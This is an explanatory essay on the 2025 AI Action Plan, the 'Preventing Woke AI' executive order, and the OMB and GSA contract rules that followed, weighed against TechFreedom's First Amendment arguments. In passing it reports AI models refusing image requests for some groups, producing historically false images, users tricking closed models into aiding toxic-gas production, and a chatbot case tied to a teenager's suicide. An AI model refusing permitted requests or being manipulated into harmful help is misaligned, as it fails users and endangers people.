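# Berin Szóka and TechFreedom on Trump's AI Action Plan and the "Preventing Woke AI" order

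## The Action Plan, the "woke AI" order and the free speech rules behind the dispute

On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump's administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a national strategy for artificial intelligence. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions on the large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies may buy. LLMs are AI systems, trained on text, that write answers to users' requests. One of the conditions is "ideological neutrality". This makes the order a free speech matter because some official has to decide which answers are neutral, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what officials may do to speech based on the opinion it expresses.

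Berin Szóka, one of the people pressing that objection, is president of TechFreedom, a nonprofit technology policy think tank that favors light regulation and strong protection for speech. He wrote *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026) with Andy Jung, TechFreedom's AI policy counsel, and Santana Boulton, a legal fellow there. They treat an AI system's answers as the speech of the company that developed the system. They do not object to ordinary consumer law. If a chatbot recommends a product because the chatbot's owner has a hidden financial interest, they think that may well be deceptive and that the government may act. But they deny that an agency may rule on whether an answer is biased.

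### How the plan and the order came about

In Trump's first week in office, Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, directed officials to write an AI action plan. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information, inviting anyone to send in ideas by March 15. The stated aims were to keep the United States dominant in AI and to spare private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, has 10,068 responses in its official collection, *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*. The White House said they covered subjects from chip manufacturing to workforce training. TechFreedom also had recommendations for the plan.

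Most of the 23-page AI Action Plan, released in July, pleased the industry, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025). Trump signed three executive orders to go with it: one to speed up permits for power plants and data centers, one to promote exports of American technology, and one on "woke AI". Both the plan and the "woke AI" order address neutrality in federal purchasing, but only the order has legal force within the government, because an executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, immediately objected, calling neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use to advance its own ideology.

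### What the order requires

Trump gives his reasons at the start of the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). He writes that one AI model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. A third told a user not to "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump blames "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which the order describes broadly. It covers the distortion of facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Much of the later legal trouble comes from combining a complaint about accuracy with a list of contested ideas.

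The operative part tells agency heads to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first is truth-seeking. Models "shall be truthful" when users ask for "factual information or analysis". They must also "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires LLMs to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Their answers may not be slanted toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers also may not "intentionally encode" political or ideological judgments in what a model writes, unless the user asks for those judgments or has ready access to them. So a model may write a one-sided speech for an official who asks for one. It seems that a model may also be designed to lean in some direction, provided the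 user can readily find that out.

A later passage supports that reading. The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, 120 days to write guidance. The guidance had to let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by being open about ideological judgments, for example by disclosing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the model's specifications or evaluation results. It had to avoid, where practicable, making vendors hand over model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. OMB also had to account for technical limits, give vendors latitude in how they comply, and make exceptions as appropriate for national security systems. Finally, it had to list factors for deciding whether the principles should apply to models that agencies build themselves or to AI other than LLMs.

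Agencies enforce the order through their contracts. Every federal LLM contract signed after the guidance must require compliance with both principles, and agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then ends the contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays the cost of decommissioning the model.

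The order applies to models the government buys, so a company that sells nothing to federal agencies has no duty under it. Trump writes in the order that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### From guidance to contract clause

OMB's 120-day deadline was November 20, 2025. Its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), is dated December 11. It restates the two principles almost word for word, keeps the exception for what users prompt or can see, and drops the phrase "such as DEI". The word "woke" appears only in the title of the order.

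Russell Vought, OMB's director, turned the principles mostly into paperwork. Every agency shopping for an LLM must request four things from the vendor:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product
- user guides
- a channel through which users can report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance may ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad and changes made to satisfy any regulator other than the federal government. It may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. Vought sets no score that a model must reach, and he acknowledges that neutrality will matter less than truthfulness for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The requirements are enforceable because the memorandum instructs agencies to make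 them "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to rewrite their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), dated May 8, passes the guidance on to the department's contracting officers. The memorandum lapses after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

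The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more than any single department here because it negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. In March 2026, it circulated a first draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which put DEI back in and left out the exception for users. GSA published a second version in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on June 17, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 36559). Lawyers generally called it a proposed rule, but in the notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, GSA more cautiously described it as a draft clause on which it wanted comments before a "deviation and/or formal rulemaking".

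The June draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it was stricter about neutrality. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the March draft required "commercial efforts" toward neutrality, while the June draft required contractors to "ensure" it, even when the model came from another company. The ban on partisan judgments now covered specific techniques. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), contractors could not embed such judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning (further training for a purpose), reference documents the model looks up, or system prompts.

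Under the order, a vendor with an openly opinionated model could comply with the neutrality principle by publishing the system prompt that produces the opinions. The passage Venable quotes from the June draft has no exception for disclosure, and it lists the system prompt among the forbidden methods. In this respect the draft was stricter than the order it was supposed to carry out.

The June draft's financial terms were easier on contractors than the March draft's. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the contractor would owe decommissioning costs only after receiving a specific written notice and failing to fix the problem, and only up to a cap. Lawyers disagreed about whether the June draft kept the March draft's ban on AI systems refusing requests because of their provider's discretionary policies. Pullin and colleagues wrote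 that the ban was gone, whereas Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, listed it among the provisions that stayed.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the industry critics of the result, K. Sophie Will (2026) reported for FedScoop in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. At the end of September GSA issued a much softer text as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations for a whole category of contracts without first completing a rulemaking. Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and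 objectively.

| Text | What the vendor must do | DEI as an example | Exception for judgments the user prompts or can see | Decommissioning costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, July 2025 | Comply with both principles | Yes | Yes | Vendor pays, after a reasonable period to cure |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance | Yes | No | Vendor pays; no cure period, no cap |
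| GSA draft, June 2026 | "Ensure" compliance | No | None in the passage Venable quotes | Vendor pays after written notice and failure to fix; cap left blank |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Make "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity | No | Not needed, since the ban on partisan judgments is gone | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The government may still run automated tests of a model for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft, and may now suspend use of the model at any time. Contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the principles if the government asks. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said she did not know exactly what the phrase means and worried that officials could use it as code for content they dislike. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement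 law at George Washington University, was relieved by the cuts but noted that GSA has little discretion while the order remains in force.

The clause took effect as agency policy on October 19, but as of December 2026 it is not yet a formal regulation. A rulemaking with another round of public comment is supposed to follow, but GSA gave no date for it. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add the clause to its main schedule of supplier contracts on November 6. The order and the OMB guidance still bind agencies, and they include the neutrality principle that GSA has largely removed from its own text.

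### Five free speech concepts

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. A newspaper can reject an article without violating anyone's First Amendment rights, but an official who orders it to do so probably does violate them. Five terms from First Amendment law recur in the argument over AI and bias.

*Viewpoint discrimination* occurs when the government treats speech differently because of the opinion it expresses. A city would do this if it granted park permits for rallies supporting a new stadium but refused them for rallies opposing it. The order can be accused of viewpoint discrimination because DEI is the only "dogma" it mentions.

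The government can violate the First Amendment without banning speech. An *unconstitutional condition* requires someone to give up a constitutional right to receive a government benefit, as when a state pays unemployment benefits only to people who promise not to criticize the governor. The main constitutional question about the order is whether a neutrality term in a federal contract is such a condition. The question is hard because the government must be able to choose what it buys.

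*Jawboning* is informal government pressure on a private company to change what it says or carries. For example, a mayor might phone a billboard company and hint that it may have trouble with its permits unless it takes down an advertisement attacking the police. Jawboning like this is hard to challenge, largely because no law has changed and there is no written decision to appeal.

The last two terms matter most for the Federal Trade Commission's proposal to treat some biased AI answers as consumer deception. *Commercial speech* does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", a Supreme Court phrase that Szóka and colleagues quote. An example is a grocer's flyer offering apples at a dollar a pound. The First Amendment protects commercial speech less than other speech, so a regulator can more easily punish a false price in the flyer than a false claim in a pamphlet about farm policy.

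*Compelled speech* is a statement that the government forces a private speaker to make. A law requiring every homeowner to put up a sign praising the governor would compel speech. A law requiring ingredient labels on food also does, but few people object to it. So a company that complains of compelled speech still has to show why its required statement is more like the sign than the label.

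## What TechFreedom asked for in 2025 and what the Action Plan adopted

TechFreedom dates its comments on the Action Plan to March 15, 2025, the submission deadline. TechFreedom (2025) announced them on March 17 in a press release, *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open-Source Models*. The release lists no signatories and quotes only Andy Jung, then the group's associate counsel, so its arguments are attributable to Jung, not Szóka. TechFreedom wanted the plan to state that existing laws already regulate AI, enforce those laws before adding new ones, promote open-source AI and uphold the First Amendment.

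### Existing law before new rules

Jung called it a "widespread myth" that AI is unregulated. Most laws apply to what people do, whatever tools they use. An employer who refuses to hire women breaks the same law whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applications. Jung wanted the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other agencies to use their existing powers against AI practices that harm consumers. He thought those powers could address most policy concerns about AI.

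AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the plan's policy sections, does not state that existing laws already regulate AI. The closest passage recommends that regulators explore, over time, how to use tests of AI systems when they apply existing law. The White House seems to have taken the point for granted, but it did not adopt Jung's request that the plan state it openly at the start.

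The Action Plan adopted about half of TechFreedom's second request. It takes a light-touch approach to regulation, directing OMB to work with every agency to find rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, then revise or repeal them. Jung also wanted agencies to police harmful AI practices, but the plan instead calls for a review of all FTC investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they do not advance "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". It also calls for the FTC to seek to change or set aside past orders that impose such burdens. The review could leave sound cases alone, but the plan includes no instruction to bring more of them.

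### Open models and the marginal risk test

Anyone can download and change an open model. A closed model stays on computers its developer controls, and customers send it requests. Jung wanted every federal agency to judge open models by their *marginal* risks and benefits, a test that NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had used in a 2024 report. Under this test, agencies count only the risks that making a model's weights widely available adds beyond those of closed models and other existing technologies.

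Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to make a toxic gas and 10 succeed using library books and search engines. Closed models raise the number to 12, because a few users trick them into helping. Once an open model is also available, 13 succeed. The open model's marginal risk is one additional success, since 12 people would have succeeded without it.

That extra success could come from things only an open model allows. The user can strip out its safety training and run it at home, where no company can see the requests or close the account, and the developer cannot recall the copies. But much of the benefit comes from the same features. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to an outside company, and researchers can study the weights directly. An agency applying the test has to weigh these added benefits against the one added success,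 and ask whether a rule aimed only at open models makes sense when 12 of the 13 successes do not depend on them.

The risks of open models are hard to quantify. NTIA acknowledged that nobody yet knew how tricking future closed models into helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons would compare with adapting open ones for the same purpose. The answer might change with the size of the model and the skill of the user. Comparing each new open model only with those already available can also mislead, because if each is slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* nonetheless advised against restricting the wide availability of weights at that time.

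TechFreedom was interested in the test before the Action Plan. In September 2024, it objected to draft safety guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Jung complained that NIST ignored the benefits of openness and told developers of open models to guard against misuse whether or not closed models posed comparable risks.

The White House adopted the goal of the third request but did not tell agencies to apply its test, a marginal risk analysis. It wrote that the government should "create a supportive environment for open models" and that developers should decide whether to release them. It also proposed better access to computing power for startups and academics, and help for smaller businesses that want to use open models.

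Other groups had also asked for support for open models. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centered AI, and two other Stanford centers listed "open innovation" as the first of four priorities in their response. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, devoted its first two recommendations to open source. So the overlap between TechFreedom's request and the plan is not evidence that TechFreedom influenced the plan.

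### Who decides what counts as biased

Jung accepted that people have reason to worry about the accuracy of AI answers. He wanted competition to address this, with companies free to adopt clear standards of their own. He did not want the plan to define what is "ideological" or biased. He argued that any such definition would be "inherently political" and "content-based", and would serve only to dictate the results the government prefers.

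Suppose a chatbot tells an official that raising the minimum wage has a small effect on jobs. To grade that answer for bias, the official needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would be. Economists disagree about that, so any grading standard favors one side, which makes the definition of bias political. The rule is also content-based, because applying it requires looking at the content of the speech. A ban on using a loudspeaker to criticize the mayor is content-based, while a limit on its volume is not. Courts are much more suspicious of content-based rules. Jung's argument is weaker for plain factual errors, since an official needs no political opinion to see that a chatbot has the wrong date for an election.

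Mittelsteadt (2025), a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, gave similar advice for more practical reasons in *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information*. He argued that developers cannot eliminate bias, because models are probabilistic and their training data is so vast that nobody can test every possible answer. Trying to meet an official standard would require more testing and monitoring and slow down releases. He pointed out that OpenAI had answered Google's Deep Research product with its own in six weeks, and thought such speed was possible only because companies could concentrate on design rather than ideology.

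Mittelsteadt wanted to leave ideological variety to the market. He wrote that Anthropic draws on the United Nations' declaration of human rights while xAI emphasizes "Reasoning from First Principles", and that users can compare them. These company descriptions are thin evidence, because they don't show that the models' answers differ. He also asked the administration to oppose *government-imposed* ideological bias, partly to set an example for states and future administrations.

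A cheap and reliable bias test would resolve much of Mittelsteadt's objection but not Jung's, because the government would still choose what counts as neutral. Mittelsteadt's argument, unlike Jung's, does not depend on how courts apply the First Amendment to AI.

The White House took up TechFreedom's free speech theme but contradicted its specific request, though only for AI that the government buys. In *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values", the White House wrote that government policy should not interfere with free expression in AI. It then recommended that agencies contract only with developers of frontier (most advanced) LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The plan's policy sections do not define ideological bias. Contracting officers need a definition to apply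 the condition, and the order signed the same day supplied one.

Two other recommendations in the section require judgments about ideas. One is for NIST to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, and the other is for the government to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. Neither sets rules for what an American developer's model may say.

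### Can the FCC override state AI laws?

In September 2025, OSTP (2025), the White House science office, asked the public which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI, as the Action Plan had recommended. Szóka, Jung and James Dunstan, TechFreedom's senior counsel, replied on October 27. They spent much of their filing on a different part of the plan, which told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its work. FCC chair Brendan Carr was already interested. Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025) reported that he said the agency might be able to block "heavy handed" state laws, but that experts doubted it had the authority.

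Szóka and his TechFreedom colleagues want Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws "as quickly as possible", meaning that federal law would displace them. Congress can do this because the Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. But an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court held in a 1986 case about the FCC.

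Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, and Szóka and colleagues argue that AI is not a communications service. A 2020 federal law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't require a network, and a model can run entirely inside one data center. Its answers often travel over the internet, but Szóka and colleagues compare this to produce traveling by highway, which doesn't give the Department of Transportation authority to regulate farming.

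The FCC sometimes claims "ancillary" authority over matters that Congress did not mention but that bear on the agency's assigned work. Courts require such claims to have a clear basis in a statute. In 2005, a federal appeals court blocked FCC rules meant to protect broadcasters' copyrighted material, because the rules appeared to be "ancillary to nothing". The FCC has also long declined to regulate companies that provide content over the internet, even when it regulated the broadband providers that carry the content. Szóka and colleagues argue that an AI company, like Netflix, does not fall under the FCC's authority just because it uses a lot of network capacity.

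Carr has suggested relying on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state and local requirements that prevent a company, outright or in effect, from providing telecommunications service. Szóka and colleagues reply that courts require a substantial obstacle, not just a higher cost. They add that AI is not telecommunications, which the act defines as transmitting information of the user's choosing without changing it.

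Even if AI is not itself telecommunications under that definition, a state AI law could obstruct a telecommunications company, and Section 253 protects those companies. For example, a state might restrict a phone company's use of AI to manage traffic on its network. This is the best argument for FCC action, and the trade association INCOMPAS made a version of it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026), INCOMPAS called the proposed preemption "targeted" because it would not regulate AI models in general. The group pointed to state limits on AI in network management, fraud prevention and the automation of permits.

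Szóka and colleagues do not rule out this argument, since they accept that the FCC may have authority where a communications system is directly involved. But it would apply to only a small share of state AI laws. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, made that point to the FCC in December 2025. Their examples included state laws on using AI to set rents and on letting consumers opt out of important automated decisions. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes them as writing that none of these is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks".

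The cost of complying with different state laws does not give the FCC the power to write a national rule, though supporters of quick federal action can also cite that cost as a reason to want one while Congress fails to agree.

President Trump tried again with an executive order in December 2025. It told the FCC to start a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Carr said the agency was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal preemption move since then and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The dispute was still going in December 2026, when Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*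 (2026) covered a debate between a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate.

### Clearer deception rules and a regulatory sandbox

Szóka and colleagues think the FTC clearly has authority over AI under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. In one easy case, DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", and the FTC charged that the service could not do what a human lawyer does.

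The Rytr case is harder. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, one of which was writing customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this feature's likely purpose was to produce fake reviews, and it charged Rytr with giving users the means to deceive. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who was FTC chairman by the time of TechFreedom's filing. Rytr settled, so no court ruled on the charge. Szóka and colleagues write that companies had settled all of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI. Makers of other writing tools therefore cannot easily tell whether the same theory applies to them.

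Szóka and colleagues asked the FTC to hold public workshops and then publish a draft policy statement for comment. They wanted the statement to give concrete examples of unfair and deceptive AI practices and explain why each is unlawful. They admit that it would not bind the FTC and would be a second-best substitute for court rulings. The policy statement the FTC proposed in 2026 instead addressed state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs".

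The filing also supports regulatory sandboxes, which the Action Plan had recommended. A sandbox lets a company try out a product without meeting every rule that normally applies, while regulators collect data on the results. Consumer protection law can stay in force. Szóka and colleagues recommend modeling sandboxes on the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. The bill would let AI developers and users apply for waivers from federal rules and require the White House science office to report to Congress each year on benefits and harms. Applicants would have to explain why their product's benefits outweigh its risks, including the risk of unfair or deceptive practices. That would be hard without the FTC guidance Szóka and colleagues requested.

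## Whether federal contracts may depend on an AI model's neutrality

The order drew objections within days. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) said that the order's ideological expectations threaten free speech, and the Brennan Center (2025) argued that the order would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025) reported in *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Senator Ed Markey urged AI companies to reject both the order and the Action Plan as unconstitutional.

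Szóka's recorded position comes from later work, mostly about threats from regulators rather than government purchasing. In September 2025, after FCC chair Brendan Carr threatened Disney-ABC over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, Szóka said in TechFreedom's *FCC's Threats Violate First Amendment, Deny Due Process* that the agency has no authority to police content "for bias or balance". In March 2026, he called later threats by Carr "unlawful jawboning" in TechFreedom's *FCC Threats Against Broadcasters Violate the First Amendment*.

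Szóka (2025), in *The First Amendment's red line between the expressive and commercial realms*, argues that this sort of pressure works because companies are afraid of angering Trump, so they settle. As long as they do, rhetoric and vague legal theories may be enough to "bully the tech sector into submission", and no judge considers whether the theories are sound. He counts AI providers among the targets. As an example, he cites the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, which accepted terms on political bias to get the FTC's approval for their merger.

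Szóka comes closest to discussing federal contracts in the July 2026 filing to the FTC, where he and his colleagues treat the neutrality pledges in GSA's June draft as statements made under government compulsion. Their point concerns deception law, and they do not argue that the contract clause itself is unconstitutional.

A constitutional case against the order therefore has to combine TechFreedom's general arguments with other people's. It must show that a model's answers are its developer's speech, that a neutrality test discriminates by viewpoint, and that refusing a contract over neutrality is pressure on speech and not just a buyer's choice. TechFreedom has argued for the first two claims, but one of its lawyers has come close to conceding that such a refusal is just a buyer's choice.

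### Are a model's answers speech?

TechFreedom relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). After the big platforms banned Trump in 2021, Texas and Florida passed laws that in effect made social media companies carry posts they wanted to remove. The Supreme Court wrote that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that a state may not interfere to get a mix it prefers. Szóka reads this as giving platforms the same rights as newspapers, which the government cannot force to print material.

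Corbin Barthold, TechFreedom's internet policy counsel, extends the argument to AI in *AI + 1A* (2026). An AI company chooses the training data, sets the goals of later training and decides what the model should refuse to do. Barthold compares these choices to a newspaper editor's. His example, which Trump also cites in the order, is Google's Gemini drawing Asian Vikings and Black Nazis. People blamed Google because they understood that it controlled the result, and Google changed it.

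*Moody* is weaker support than this may suggest. Barthold acknowledges that the passage about editing was not strictly necessary to the ruling. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of situations the laws covered. The majority also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and a chatbot's answer depends heavily on what the user asked.

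Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a further doubt in a separate opinion. She asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves it to an LLM to decide which posts are hateful and remove them. She did not answer the question, but Judge Anne Conway relied on it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother had sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with its chatbot, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. Conway refused to dismiss it. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a model's output is speech. The case then settled, leaving the question unresolved.

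Barthold replies first that the law has never required a human decision behind each element of protected speech. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a parade whose organizers let nearly anyone march, and Jackson Pollock's paintings are protected even though he did not know where every drop of paint would land. Second, readers have rights of their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required Americans to send in a postcard before receiving communist propaganda by mail. If people may read that, Barthold argues, they may read a chatbot's answers, whoever or whatever wrote them.

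Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, reject both replies. They argue that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech, and that nobody has a speech right to receive what isn't speech. Barthold answers that information is valuable to a reader whatever its source. Some Supreme Court language supports him, but people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, so that case doesn't settle whether readers have a right to receive a model's output.

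This uncertainty matters less for the order than for a suit like *Garcia*. The neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments. When the government accuses a vendor of violating it, the government is alleging that the vendor made the kind of deliberate choice about its model's output that Barrett was looking for. The truth-seeking principle also covers factual errors, such as a wrong date, and a vendor would have more trouble claiming protection for those.

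The readers' rights argument adds little here. A federal employee whose office chatbot avoids politics can still ask a different one at home.

### Is a neutrality test a viewpoint test?

Jung had already objected in March 2025 that any official definition of bias is political. *Moody* gives that objection some legal support, because the Court wrote that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Szóka and colleagues quote that line in arguing against the FTC.

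The order's wording makes it easier to challenge than a plain neutrality rule, because it singles out DEI as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies. Suppose one model volunteers that systemic racism explains a gap in home ownership, and another volunteers that it doesn't. Both have taken a side on a contested question, but the order lists only the first model's idea as a suspect concept.

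The order, on which the conservative activist Christopher Rufo advised, can reasonably be defended. Its ban covers partisan judgments of every kind, and DEI is only an example. Trump also presents the rule as a buyer's duty not to acquire models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A history lesson that includes Asian Vikings is wrong regardless of one's opinion of DEI.

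That reasoning fits the Viking example better than it fits "unconscious bias" or "systemic racism", which are also on the list and which a model might discuss accurately. OMB helped the government's case by leaving "such as DEI" out of its guidance. A challenger to the guidance alone would probably need evidence that officials were enforcing it against one side.

The government might defend neutrality as a check on a few dominant companies. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which concerned a requirement that cable systems carry local broadcast channels. In 1994 the Court recognized the government's interests but sent the case back to the lower court, and in 1997 it upheld the requirement. Szóka answers that cable operators controlled the only wire that could bring many channels into a home, under franchises from local governments, and that no technology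 company has comparable power. He adds that the government's legitimate interest in *Turner* was the survival of broadcasters, not a better balance of opinion.

Vagueness is a separate problem. Szóka argued in the March 2026 statement about broadcasters that unclear standards invite arbitrary enforcement, citing *FCC v. Fox* (2012), in which the Court found the FCC's indecency policy too vague as applied to the broadcasts at issue. A coalition including EPIC objected that GSA's June draft did not explain how to measure terms such as "historical accuracy", and the Business Software Alliance called the proposal "infeasible", according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump's Proposed 'Woke' AI Ban*.

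Courts tolerate more vagueness when the government spends money than when it punishes people. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal arts agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding grants, but left open a challenge if officials used the standard to penalize particular views. So vagueness that might invalidate an FCC penalty may not invalidate a contract term, at least until someone can show how officials apply it.

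### Buyer or censor?

When the government buys something for its own use, it may be entitled to include a neutrality term in the contract, even if that term favors some viewpoints. The dispute centers on two Supreme Court cases about public funding.

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Court upheld a rule that barred government-funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. It reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, and that a clinic could still discuss abortion in a separate program with its own money.

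By contrast, in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, or AOSI (2013), the Court struck down a condition on federal money for fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, as applied to the American groups that sued. Congress had required recipients to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. A group couldn't profess that belief when spending federal money and then stay neutral in its other work, so the condition controlled its speech outside the program.

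A court applying these cases asks whether a condition defines what the government is paying for or uses the payment to control what the recipient says elsewhere. The justices admitted in AOSI that the line between the two is hardly clear.

The order looks more like *Rust*. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out, in an analysis carried in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Evaluating the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (2025), that the order applies only to models the government buys. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also considers the order unlikely to violate the First Amendment.

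Barthold himself concedes that the order "just might be constitutional" for the same reason. He cites *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), in which the Court let a city keep a donated Ten Commandments monument in its park while refusing a religious group's monument. Permanent monuments in a public park are the city's own speech, even when private people made them, and a city may choose its own message. An agency that puts a vendor's chatbot on its website can argue that it is also choosing how to speak. The argument fits less naturally when only employees see the model, but the agency can then say that it is choosing its office equipment.

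The Action Plan is harder to defend than the order. The plan's condition for contractors applies to "their systems", as quoted in FedScoop's *Vetting of ideological bias in AI models in new Trump plan*. Read literally, that phrase covers every system a developer makes, including the chatbot it offers the public.

Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, drew the same distinction in an email quoted in *Trump's AI strategy trades guardrails for growth in race against China*. He thought the government would likely violate the First Amendment if it refused all business with any company that produces a non-neutral model. Buying only models that are neutral enough would be "more constitutionally defensible", he wrote, though hard to carry out because neutrality is so difficult to define. He added that an order might be more viable if it let each agency decide what accuracy and neutrality require.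 Szóka's warning about broadcasters suggests a risk in that approach, since discretion also lets officials play favorites.

### When pressure goes beyond the contract

Officials can also pressure a company without writing anything into a contract. In the leading case, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it and offered them leniency on unrelated violations if they did. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed. NetChoice, the technology trade group that brought *Moody*, summarizes the ruling as allowing officials to criticize a view and enforce the law, but not to use their power to punish disfavored speech, either directly or through other companies. Lakier (2026) argues in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that the decision should end a long disagreement among lower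 courts about which government actions count as informal censorship.

At the signing, Trump encouraged all American companies to join him in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", Axios reported. Without a threat, that is ordinary persuasion. It would go beyond persuasion if a procurement official told a vendor that its federal business depended on changing its public chatbot.

This is difficult to prove, especially for a chatbot's users. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states sued over the Biden administration's demands that platforms act against posts about Covid-19 and other subjects. The Court held that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not clearly linked the removal of their posts to government pressure. The platforms had their own reasons to remove some of the same material. To get an order against future pressure,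 the plaintiffs also had to show that they were likely to suffer the same harm again.

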